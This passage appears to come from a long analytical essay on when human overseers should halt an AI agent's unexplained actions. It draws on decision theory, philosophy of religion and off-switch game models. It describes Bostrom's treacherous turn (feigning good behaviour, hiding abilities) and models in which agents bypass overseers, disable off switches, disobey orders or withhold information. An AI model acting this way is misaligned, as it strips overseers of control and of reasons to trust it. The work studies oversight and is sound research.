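Waiting is worthwhile only if the overseer will know more afterwards. This is a serious problem when the capability gap is wide. If the engineer would understand the deletion no better tomorrow, waiting is worth only 3.5 hours, so she should permit it now. Wykstra's one-month-old likewise wouldn't understand her vaccination any better after another day.

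The engineer therefore needs to use the delay to get new information. Besides trying the deletion on a copy of the servers, she could ask the team that created the folder, or ask the agent where the other copy of the files is and look there.

None of these checks requires her to understand the agent's plan. If the company's records show that no program or person has used the folder for three years, the deletion is probably safe, whatever the agent's reason for it. Checks like this are much less useful when an action would cause harm only through a long chain of later steps, because then the overseer has to understand the plan to know what to check.

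The engineer can estimate *q* from past cases. If engineers settled 60 of the last 100 similar questions within a day, *q* is about 60%. If they settled only 6, she should decide immediately. *q* also tends to fall as the delay goes on, because people try the most promising checks first. With the figures for the folder, she should stop waiting once she has less than a 20% chance of finding out during the next day. She should then return to the threshold formula with her current estimate of harm, and permit the deletion if that is still 5% or halt it if the failed search has raised the estimate above 9%.

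Sometimes people can learn about an action only by taking it, which Fisher and Hanemann call *dependent learning*. An oil company that wants to know whether there is enough oil off the California coast has to drill exploratory wells. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. But biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann think that people can usually learn about environmental costs in this way, without development.

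If an overseer can learn only by letting the agent act, they should look for a small trial, like an exploratory well. The engineer could let the agent delete one folder out of a thousand and see whether anything breaks. But a small trial won't reveal harms that appear only at full scale, and an agent with aims of its own might behave well until the trial is over. The engineer might do better to have the agent move the folder to an archive for a month, which makes the action reversible while she waits for complaints.

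### When halting is irreversible

In the folder example, the engineer can postpone the deletion until tomorrow. The argument for waiting depends on being able to act later, which many halts don't allow.

The OECD gives climate policy as an example. Governments that postpone cutting emissions avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, which may also be irreversible. An overseer faces the same problem if an AI agent tries to install an unfamiliar security patch while attackers are looking for a way in. With the same figures as in the folder example, installing the patch immediately is better than waiting if there is more than a 3% chance that attackers do 100 hours of damage during the day's delay.

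Waiting may also lose an opportunity. For example, the agent might be about to submit a bid an hour before the deadline. With the same figures, waiting is worse than acting now if the chance of losing the opportunity is more than about 35%. In an emergency, that chance may be close to 100%, and stopping may not be safe either, as when a self-driving car's power is cut halfway round a bend.

Stopping an operation halfway can be worse than finishing it or never starting it. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, a halt may leave some records in each and neither database usable. Undoing the completed steps doesn't always help. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with Git, a program that tracks versions of code. They committed (saved) changes while merging two versions, then followed the documented procedure for undoing the commit. This restored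 the files, but Git had lost its record that a merge was in progress. An overseer who wants to stop a long operation should know beforehand where it can safely stop, and may have to let the current step finish.

A long pause can become a refusal without anyone deciding to refuse. If the engineer holds back the deletion and nobody investigates, the company eventually loses the 4.5 hours it could have expected to gain, in addition to what it loses from the delay itself. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually, even when no deadline passes. A pause should therefore have a time limit, a person responsible for investigating, and a rule for what happens if they find nothing.

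Halting can also be irreversible, so the overseer needs some way to compare it with letting the action continue. Irreversibility is hard to define, however. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Even the hour that the engineer spends waiting can't be recovered. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a precautionary principle under which people pay a premium to freeze the status quo while they learn more. The engineer's hour of waiting fits that description only if the halt really does freeze the status quo. The comparison depends on how many valuable choices each option leaves open, and how likely the overseer is to learn something that would change which one to take.

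### Measuring irreversibility

AI researchers first tried to measure this for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. An agent that earns its reward for crossing a room has no reason to walk around a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty:

reward − *β* × (deviation from a baseline state)

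where *β* controls how much the penalty matters. The agent should then avoid the vase but still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. But then any irreversible change brings the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead measures how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

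average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

*R*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the agent is already at *y*, 0 if it can never get there from *x*, and usually somewhere in between, depending on how long it would take.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box aside, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. The agent took that route under the simple penalty, because pushing the box either way was technically irreversible. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

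The choice of baseline mattered just as much. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put the vase back to be smashed, because without the agent it would have broken. Comparing each step with doing nothing on that step alone avoided both problems, but it makes the same mistake as assuming that a halt is harmless. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the penalty would ignore coffee that the agent spills itself.

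Relative reachability also requires comparing every pair of states, which isn't feasible outside very simple worlds, and it gives every state equal weight. A company cares far more about being able to recover its customer records than the order of its desktop icons.

In 2019, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which looks at how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals:

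average over a set of goals of |*V*(baseline) − *V*(current)|

*V* is the most reward the agent could earn for a goal from that state. Krakovna and colleagues found that this measure also solved the box problem. It penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which seems to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. In their tests with the do-nothing baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty counted any change. However, penalising gains can also prevent an agent from making useful changes. The measure also depends on the chosen goals, and does not count damage that affects none of them. Both measures are based on what the agent can still do, so neither would necessarily penalise making a customer's secret public.

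Later researchers trained agents to estimate reversibility from experience. *POLAR (2026)* describes several methods, including one that estimates how likely one state is to come before another. POLAR itself gives a graded score to each action a language-model agent proposes. Other systems borrow from databases. SagaLLM, for example, plans a compensating action for each step and carries these out in reverse order if the job fails.

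Compensation and snapshots work better inside a computer than outside it. *Revisable by Design (2026)* notes that developers can always roll back an agent's own context, but only some of its effects on the world. *Parallax (2026)* proposes saving a copy of anything the agent is about to overwrite or delete. It also proposes requiring human approval for irreversible external actions, because restoring a copy can't unsend an email. Even internal rollback is uncommon, and *Always-On Agents (2026)* found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

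Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that AI agents can use into five classes:

| Class | What recovery involves | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing to recover | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | 31 |
| Compensable | Reaching an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | 39 |
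| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | 115 |

The researchers made these draft ratings with AI assistance. Sufi, also using AI assistance, reviewed 148 of them. He agreed with 75 and moved 67 to a more serious class, so the count of irreversible tools may be too low.

Waghmare and Sufi also found that a tool's name is a poor guide to whether people can undo its effects. Closing a browser tab destroyed an unsaved draft in some text editors and browsers but not in others. An action can also become harder to undo when other people work on its results. In eight tests, a colleague edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edits every time. Merging the versions preserved those edits, but it removed the agent's change only when the two sets of changes were in separate paragraphs. An overseer who permits an action because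 it is reversible should therefore check the results before other people build on them.

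## Whether ignorance of the agent's reasons also undermines the case for stopping it

The calculations so far assume that the engineer knows roughly what she loses by halting a good action. But if she can't see why the agent wants to delete a folder, she may not know how much she would lose by stopping it. The folder might contain a script that will corrupt the customer database at midnight, and the agent may be deleting it for that reason. Halting the deletion would then allow the script to corrupt the database.

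Even a small chance of this can reverse her decision. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the deletion saves 10 hours and a 20% chance that it loses 100. Permitting it loses an average of 12 hours, so she should halt it. Now add a chance *r* that the deletion prevents an outage that would lose 1,000 hours. This adds 1,000*r* hours to the average, so permitting the deletion is better if *r* is above 1.2%. If a more capable agent may have reasons she can't see, it is unclear how she can be sure that *r* is lower than that. Her ignorance seems to undermine the case for halting the deletion as much as the case for calling it pointless.

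### The moral paralysis objection

Philosophers have debated a very similar objection to *skeptical theism*, Wykstra and Bergmann's view that human ignorance blocks the noseeum inference about suffering. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, gives the example of a walker in the woods who finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding heavily and close to death. It seems obvious that the walker should free the child and call an ambulance. But skeptical theism implies that, for all anyone knows, the suffering is necessary for some greater good. The walker might prevent that good by intervening, or allow a great evil by doing nothing. Sehon (2010), in *The problem of evil*, argues that skeptical theism therefore leads to moral paralysis.

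Almeida and Oppy (2003), in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, set out the argument in more detail. They think that ordinary reasoning about whether to prevent an evil goes roughly like this:

1. I have a reason to prevent it.
2. I have found no stronger reason not to.
3. So there is no stronger reason not to.
4. So, all things considered, I should prevent it.

The step from 2 to 3 is a noseeum inference, which concludes that there is no reason because we can't see one. Almeida and Oppy argue that if human ignorance blocks this inference about God's reasons for allowing the evil, it should also block it about reasons for us to allow it. They conclude that a scepticism strong enough to answer the argument from evil would also disrupt ordinary moral reasoning. They don't conclude that anyone should leave the child to die, which they would find appalling.

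Bergmann replied that his scepticism concerned only the reasons that might justify God. Whether or not this reply helps theists, it doesn't help an overseer, because the agent and the engineer are both supposed to serve the company. Any hidden fact that makes the deletion good for the company is therefore also a reason not to stop it.

*The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism* (Maitzen, 2013) gives an example closer to AI oversight. An armed tribesman enters a jungle field hospital and sees a stranger in odd clothes about to cut open his wife. He has heard of magicians who save dying people by cutting them open, and he knows that he probably wouldn't recognise such a rescue if he saw one. He has no time to investigate. The stranger is a surgeon, but Maitzen argues that the tribesman is allowed to attack him, though he has no duty to. If the same is true of the engineer, she is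 allowed to halt the deletion, but a policy that *requires* her to halt it needs further support.

### Acting on the reasons one has

Michael Bergmann and Michael Rea argued in 2005 that the walker can do without the noseeum inference, which concludes that there is no reason against helping because none can be seen. As Almeida and Oppy describe the argument in *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, there is a strong reason to help the child, nobody has found a reason not to, and there is no reason to think that any investigation the walker has time for would find one. Bergmann and Rea think this is enough to show that the walker should help, even though, for all anyone knows, the child will grow up to destroy the world.

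Almeida and Oppy disagree. They argue that if saving millions of people would justify leaving the child, the walker has to judge it unlikely that leaving the child would save them. Someone who thinks the probability could be anything from 0 to 1 gets no guidance from practical reason. They compare this to crossing a room when the floorboards may be rotten and a fall would be fatal. They say that if you badly want to cross but won't estimate the chance that the boards will break, neither crossing nor staying put is irrational.

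Howard-Snyder (2009), in *Epistemic Humility, Arguments from Evil, and Moral Skepticism*, argues that the doubt comes from a person's moral theory. If whether an action is right depends on all its consequences, the walker should have been in doubt before anyone mentioned hidden reasons, because nobody can foresee them all. If it depends on things the walker can usually know, hidden reasons create no doubt. *Agnosticism, the Moral Skepticism Objection, and Commonsense Morality* continues this argument in a reply to Maitzen.

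It makes more sense to judge overseers by how well they decide on the evidence they have than by all the consequences of their decisions. But the engineer still needs some evidence about *r*, so Howard-Snyder's reply doesn't solve Almeida and Oppy's problem.

The engineer can often estimate *r* from what happened after earlier halts. Suppose engineers have halted 250 similar actions and none of the halts led to an outage. If the true rate were 1.2%, there would have been about a 95% chance of at least one outage, so *r* is probably lower than that. This assumes that the new deletion resembles the earlier actions and that someone would have traced an outage back to a halt. If the deletion might prevent a much larger loss, such as 10,000 hours, she would need about 2,500 uneventful halts for the same confidence.

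She may also be able to stop the deletion and deal with the danger another way. If the agent warns her about the midnight script, she can suspend the script and keep the folder, without having to decide whether deleting it was the best solution.

### Whether the unknowns cancel out

Another reply is that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel each other out. The child in the woods might grow up to be a tyrant or to stop one. If the walker has no more reason to expect one than the other, neither possibility should affect the decision.

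Philosophers discuss this problem under the name *cluelessness*. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any action could have enormous effects that nobody can foresee, and Lenman doubts that people can assume those effects cancel out. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defends the assumption in simple cases, where the evidence is symmetrical. But she thinks it fails in complex cases, where there are specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a charity that saves lives may also change the size of the population, with further effects that could be good or bad.

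An unexplained action by a capable agent isn't a simple case either, because the agent chose it. Suppose that 10 of the company's 10,000 folders will each cause an outage unless deleted, and that deleting any of another 10 will cause an equally bad outage. Deleting a random folder is as likely to prevent an outage as to cause one. But a capable agent with the right goal might propose deleting 100 ordinary folders, 5 that would cause an outage if kept, and none that would cause one if deleted. The chance that a proposed deletion prevents an outage is then 1 in 21, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a random folder. The engineer has good reason to think that the hidden considerations favour permitting the deletion.

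However, this depends on the agent's goal. If the agent earns a reward for every outage it repairs, it might instead propose 5 folders whose deletion would *cause* an outage. It could be just as skilled, and its proposals just as puzzling to the engineer. Danaher describes Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, but has some sympathy with the opposing view that more intelligent beings are more likely to discover moral truths and act on them. Even if the opposing view were true in general, it wouldn't give the engineer much reason to trust a particular agent with her company's data.

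The threshold formula can account for this uncertainty about the goal. Suppose the agent's unexplained actions gain an average of 20 hours if its goal is acceptable and lose an average of 400 if it isn't. Permitting them is then better than halting them only if the chance of an unacceptable goal is below 20/420, or about 4.8%. If a more capable agent doubles both figures, the limit stays the same. Greater capability supports permitting unexplained actions only if it increases the benefits of an acceptable goal proportionally more than the harms of an unacceptable one, or if there is separate evidence that the agent's goal is acceptable.

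### When the probabilities are unknown

Sometimes the engineer can't give a precise probability. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and the rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the deletion has the following possible results, in hours gained or lost. In the last column, an outage is coming anyway and the deletion only shortens it.

| | The folder is useless | The company needs the folder | The folder will cause an outage |
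|---|---|---|---|
| Permit the deletion | +10 | −100 | −80 |
| Halt it | 0 | 0 | −120 |

Under Wald's *maximin* rule, the engineer picks the option whose worst result is least bad. She should therefore permit the deletion, because she could lose at most 100 hours by permitting it and 120 by halting it. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed *minimax regret*, under which she compares each result with the best she could have achieved in the same circumstances. Halting could leave her at most 40 hours worse off than the correct choice would have, while permitting could leave her 100 hours worse off, so under this rule she should halt.

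She could instead treat all the possibilities as equally likely. With the three columns above, halting is better. But if she lists three ways the folder might cause an outage, there are five possibilities, and permitting becomes better. It would be strange for her decision to depend on how finely she divides the outages.

She can do better by using what she knows to narrow the range of probabilities. If the chance that the company needs the folder is between 15% and 30%, and the chance that the folder will cause an outage is at most 10%, halting is better by at least 3.5 hours throughout the range, so she doesn't need precise probabilities. If the chance that the company needs the folder could be as low as 5%, some probabilities in the range would favour permitting, and she would need more information or another rule for choosing. Almeida and Oppy's range from 0 to 1 is the extreme case,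 and an overseer with records of similar actions should rarely have a range that wide.

Like the threshold formula, none of these rules helps if the engineer is free to imagine an unlimited disaster on each side.

### The treacherous turn

An agent's past record helps only if it predicts what the agent will do next. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a reason to doubt that it does. Some of his critics had proposed testing an advanced AI system in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had repeatedly behaved well. Bostrom replied that a system with harmful goals might behave well in order to be released, and reveal those goals only when people could no longer stop it. He called this the *treacherous turn*. Such a system might deliberately fail difficult tests to hide its abilities, or even accept being shut down if it predicted that its programmers would build a successor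 with similar goals.

Danaher argues that Bostrom's reply works like skeptical theism. Skeptical theists reject the inference that suffering is pointless because it seems pointless, and Bostrom rejects the inference that an AI system is benign because it seems benign. Both do so on the grounds that people can't follow the plans of a much more intelligent being.

Danaher draws two opposing conclusions from this. The first is that we should reject the idea that good behaviour is no evidence of safety, because it leads to absurd beliefs. If it were true, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson might already have been dangerous in 2015 and waiting for an opportunity to do harm. Danaher compares the idea to Hume's argument that past sunrises can't show that the sun will rise tomorrow, which people sensibly ignore in everyday life. Developers should therefore keep relying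 on careful testing.

The second conclusion is that if Bostrom is right, people should worry even more than he does. They would then have to shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the turn. The benefits AI has brought so far wouldn't show that it was good for people in the long run. Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions, but he gives one reason for favouring the second. If God created everything, everything people observe is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas tests in a contrived environment give much less evidence of an AI system's intentions.

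An overseer may be inconsistent if she refuses to infer from an agent's puzzling actions that it lacks good reasons, but still infers from its sensible-looking actions that it has them. Maitzen points out that if people understand too little about value to doubt God's goodness because of suffering, they also understand too little to affirm it because of sudden cures and averted disasters. Similarly, an engineer who excuses an agent's puzzling deletions because she can't follow its plans shouldn't be fully reassured when its actions look sensible. But an overseer who rejects both inferences would treat puzzling and sensible-looking actions alike, and would have to permit everything or halt everything.

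Good behaviour can be weak evidence that an agent is safe, which makes the choice between the reductio and the a fortiori argument less stark. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent has a harmful goal, and that a safe agent would pass a certain test 99% of the time. A pass lowers her estimate to only 4.6% if a harmful agent would pass 90% of the time, but to 2.6% if it would pass half the time. The treacherous turn is therefore a good reason to use tests that a deceptive agent would find hard to recognise or pass.

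### Deferring to the agent

If the agent usually knows better than the engineer, perhaps she should accept its judgement. A patient who rejects medical advice whenever it seems wrong to her will probably do worse than one who follows it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following it than by using their own judgement. Linda Zagzebski extended this approach to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On both views, the authority's judgement should replace the person's own. Someone who makes an exception whenever she feels sure the authority is wrong brings back the mistakes she was trying to avoid.

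Suppose that 95% of the deletions the agent proposes are good, and that the engineer correctly judges 80% of the good ones and 80% of the harmful ones. Of every 1,000 proposed deletions, she will object to 40 harmful ones and 190 good ones. So when she objects, the agent is right about 83% of the time. If she only wants her beliefs to be as accurate as possible, she should defer to it every time.

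Whether she should halt the deletion also depends on the stakes. Suppose the intervention threshold is about 9%, as it was for the folder of old data. The deletions she objects to have a 17% chance of being harmful, so she should halt them even though she believes the agent is probably right. If she judged only 60% of deletions correctly, that chance would fall to about 7% and she should let them go ahead. With these figures, her objection justifies a halt only if she judges more than about 66% of deletions correctly. Deferring to the agent therefore becomes more reasonable as the capability gap widens.

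However, this argument relies on knowing that 95% of the agent's proposals are good, which requires evidence of its goals as well as its skill. If a trusted neighbour told the tribesman that the stranger was a surgeon who had saved several villagers, the tribesman would have good reason to put down his weapon. The stranger's own assurance would be much less convincing. Similarly, an overseer who defers to an agent should have evidence of its reliability from a source the agent doesn't control.

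### Authorisation

An overseer can also halt an action because nobody authorised it, or because the agent owes an explanation that it hasn't given. Neither ground requires judging the agent's reasons. If a bank clerk tries to send a large payment without the required second signature, a supervisor can stop it even though the clerk may have an excellent reason, because the clerk isn't authorised to send it alone.

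Bergmann and Rea give a religious version of this answer, arguing that theists can rely on God's command to prevent suffering, whatever hidden reasons God may have for allowing it. Almeida and Oppy object that a God with hidden reasons for allowing a murder might also have hidden reasons for commanding people to do what they have stronger reason not to do. The engineer is in a better position because her instructions come from managers whose reasons she can usually understand or ask about.

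Almeida and Oppy also point out that a general command can be hard to apply. Someone whom God has commanded to prevent suffering still has to work out whether to stop a dentist. Similarly, a rule against harmful deletions would leave the engineer to work out which deletions are harmful. If the rule instead forbids deletions that the folder's owner hasn't approved, she only has to check the approval log. If she finds no approval there, she can rely on the noseeum inference that there probably isn't one.

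An action's lack of authorisation is a reason to halt it, but the possibility that it was preventing a harm still counts against doing so. Surgeons can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without waiting for consent. A company could similarly authorise an agent in advance to disconnect a server under attack, provided the agent explains its action afterwards. An agent could abuse this exception by inventing emergencies, so the company should limit the exception to actions that people can quickly reverse. For other urgent actions, someone with the authority to approve them should be available at short notice.

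These approvals reduce the benefit of using the agent. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, the 950 good ones saved 3,800 hours. If 100 of the 1,000 changes need approval and each approval takes 15 minutes, the approvals take 25 hours, or less than 1% of that saving. Requiring approval for every change would take 250 hours, or nearly 7%. The loss will be larger if changes have to wait in a queue, or if the people responsible refuse good changes because they don't understand them.

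The company therefore still has to decide which actions the agent may take without approval. That decision depends on the same estimates of likely harm and lost work as the threshold formula, and errors in them can make the permissions too broad or too narrow. But the company can decide in advance, using past records and advice from several people, whereas an engineer has only a few minutes to decide about a particular deletion. An authorised action may still be harmful, so the engineer should halt it if the probability of harm, given the evidence, is above the threshold.

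## Game models of an overseer and a better-informed agent

So far, the agent has proposed the same actions whatever policy the engineers adopt. But a capable agent may anticipate the policy. If it expects the engineer to halt a deletion, it might delete the folder before she can react, propose something else, or give her a better-sounding reason. The best policy then depends partly on how the agent will respond to it. Researchers study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

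### The Off-Switch Game

The simplest model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be negative. The human knows *U*. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but it is unsure what *U* is, because people can't write down everything they care about. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass her, tell her its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either switches it off or lets it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

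| Robot's choice | Human presses the off switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the server agent thinks there is an 80% chance that a deletion saves the company 10 hours and a 20% chance that it loses 30. Acting at once is worth 2 hours on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the agent waits, a rational engineer permits only a good deletion, which is worth 8 hours on average. So the agent gains 6 hours by waiting. In general, the gain is

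E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The agent's expected gain from waiting for a rational human is never negative, for the same reason that quasi-option value is never negative. It is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human. An agent that is certain which it is neither gains nor loses by waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty gives it more reason to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. The robot's reason to keep the switch also depends on the human being its only source of information about *U*. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

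### When the human makes mistakes

The robot has less reason to wait for a human's decision if the human makes mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. An engineer who oversees a much more capable agent may be in a similar position to the toddler.

Suppose the engineer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the deletion is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 8 − 14*e* hours, so the agent should act without her if *e* is above about 43%. If the agent is 98% sure that the deletion is good, this threshold falls to about 6%. A widening capability gap may make the agent surer and the engineer wrong more often.

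Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of error, in which the human is mostly wrong about things that hardly matter. That seems to describe a careless engineer better than one who can't follow the agent's plan. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though that uncertainty may not be enough.

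A policy of halting unexplained actions produces many errors of this kind. The engineers who oversaw the first server agent halted 90% of harmful changes and 60% of good ones. Suppose the agent puts the chance that a particular change is harmful at *h*, and that its estimate makes no difference to how the change looks to the engineers. A good change saves 4 hours and a harmful one loses 100, so

value of acting at once = 4(1 − *h*) − 100*h*

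value of waiting = 0.4 × 4(1 − *h*) − 0.1 × 100*h*

The agent does best to bypass the engineers when *h* is below about 2.6%, drop the change when *h* is above about 14%, and wait for them in between. If it can tell good changes from harmful ones fairly well, *h* will be below 2.6% for most of its good changes. The engineers' policy is right given what they know, but an agent with exactly the same aims still has a reason to bypass it.

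*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related choice. A human repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot uses them to work out what she wants. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying. With a less rational human, the robot gains more from disobeying in the long run but takes longer to learn what she wants, because her orders are poorer evidence.

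This assumes that the robot knows which things might matter to the human. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that ignored some of the things that mattered to the human disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. For example, if the server agent knew about storage costs but not about a legal duty to keep old records, it would treat an order to keep a folder as a mistake. Robots that considered irrelevant things as well as relevant ones obeyed more often than necessary, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

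Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should begin by obeying every order and check how often it would have disobeyed the first one. If it often would have, its idea of what people want is probably wrong, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. Their result supports letting an overseer halt actions that the agent is confident about, because the agent may be confident only because its idea of what people want leaves something out.

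### When each side has private information

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her AI assistant doesn't know the version, but it can tell whether the code for deleting the files suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are:

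| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should stop the code on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and permit it on version 2.0, where the average is +2, for an overall average of 1. The pair can average 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The assistant bypasses the human even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same goal. She can't tell legacy code from modern code, so on version 1.0 she would stop legacy code that works to avoid modern code that would crash her computer.

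When the assistant waits, she can now infer that the code is modern. If the assistant can instead tell her the type of code, it can always wait, and the pair gets an average of 2, the best possible. Garber and colleagues prove that if an assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the pair can do as well as possible with the assistant always waiting. This is a good reason for an overseer to ask a cooperative agent to explain itself. But if the agent is far more capable than the overseer, the overseer may be unable to understand everything it has observed, however willingly it explains.

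A partial explanation may make an agent less willing to wait. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which the assistant goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it is allowed one more message. Giving the human more information can have a similar effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always wait if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, it should run one of the two types of code without asking. The pair's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, so by that measure the loss of control is an improvement. But Garber and colleagues note that the payoffs may leave out some of what the human cares about, perhaps including control itself.

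These results assume that the human draws inferences from the assistant's choice to wait. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who doesn't. Giving her more information can make the outcome worse, so even an assistant that acts in her interests may have a reason to keep her less informed.

### Asking for oversight

In the models so far, waiting for a human carries no penalty. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a penalty for using people's attention and lets the game continue for many steps. At each step, the agent chooses to *play* (act on its own) or *ask*, and at the same time the human chooses to *trust* it or *oversee*. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and she oversees.

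Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, whenever the agent benefits from playing instead of asking, the human is no worse off. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the same reward. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to *κ* per step, the human may lose up to

4*κ* / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* is the weight that each step has relative to the one before. If *γ* is 0.99, this is 400*κ*. A difference in aims worth six minutes per step could therefore cost her up to 40 hours. That is a worst case, but it makes the guarantee weak for an agent that runs for a long time with even slightly different aims.

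A similar bound applies to the loss of capability. If each correction loses at most *ε* of the original task's value, oversight loses at most *ε*/(1 − *γ*) in total. With the same *γ*, if each correction loses up to an hour, the total loss could be up to 100 hours. Shutting the agent down may lose much more than a correction does, in which case the bound no longer holds.

To test the model, Overman and Bayati trained a robot to cross a grid and then put lava on its usual route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know where the robot was going, so her only correction was a random move that avoided the lava. The players learned to intervene on about 28% of steps, and the robot reached its goal without touching lava. So an overseer can be useful without understanding an agent's plan, as long as she can recognise the danger.

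Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one as the agent and the other as the human, on 114 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 new tasks, the agent asked for oversight at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. But the researchers had decided beforehand which steps were risky and rewarded the models accordingly. An overseer of a more capable agent often won't know which steps are risky, and real people might respond differently from the model that played the human.

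### The warehouse robot

Tong's model, which came up earlier, adds private information to the Oversight Game. The operator knows how much she values each result, and the warehouse robot knows whether the grab is safe. A hazardous grab topples the stack 70% of the time (−1,000 points), drops the item 20% of the time (−700) and otherwise does no immediate damage, which gives the average loss of 840. With a 30% chance of a hazard, trusting the robot seems to be worth

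0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

Her threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* = 430 for a safe grab and *L* = 840 for a hazardous one. This gives 430/1,270, or about 34%. If she also lost 100 points whenever she stepped in, the threshold would rise to 530/1,270, or about 42%.

The robot knows of the hazard but doesn't ask for oversight, because asking carries a 100-point penalty and the overseer would let the grab continue anyway. The shelf collapses even though both act sensibly given what they expect of each other.

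The failure disappears if they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. In the example, the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator is someone who would want to stop a hazardous grab. Asking about a hazard therefore saves an average of 420 points and loses 100, for a net gain of 320. Since 30% of grabs are hazardous, the average gain is 0.3 × 320, or 96 points per grab. Even if hazards were much rarer, asking about each one would still be worthwhile, because she would learn of the hazard from the request.

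The arrangement works only if the robot doesn't ask too often. If it asks about every grab, the operator learns nothing from a request. Her estimate stays at 30%, she lets every grab continue, and they lose 100 points on each request. A robot that knows she would want to stop a hazardous grab might instead ask about every hazardous grab and some safe ones. Each unnecessary request then loses 530 points, because she also halts a good grab. If the robot asks about more than roughly 60% of safe grabs, they would do better without any requests. Above about 84%, she should ignore the requests.

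Tong also shows two ways the operator might come to take requests seriously. She could learn from accidents, since in the example 90% of hazardous grabs end in a toppled stack or a dropped item and safe grabs never do. Or the robot could make a first request, even though she will ignore it, so that she believes the next one. Either way, the first hazardous grab goes ahead. That is probably acceptable in a warehouse, but an overseer who wants to prevent an irreversible disaster needs to agree beforehand on what a request means.

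### What the warehouse model leaves out

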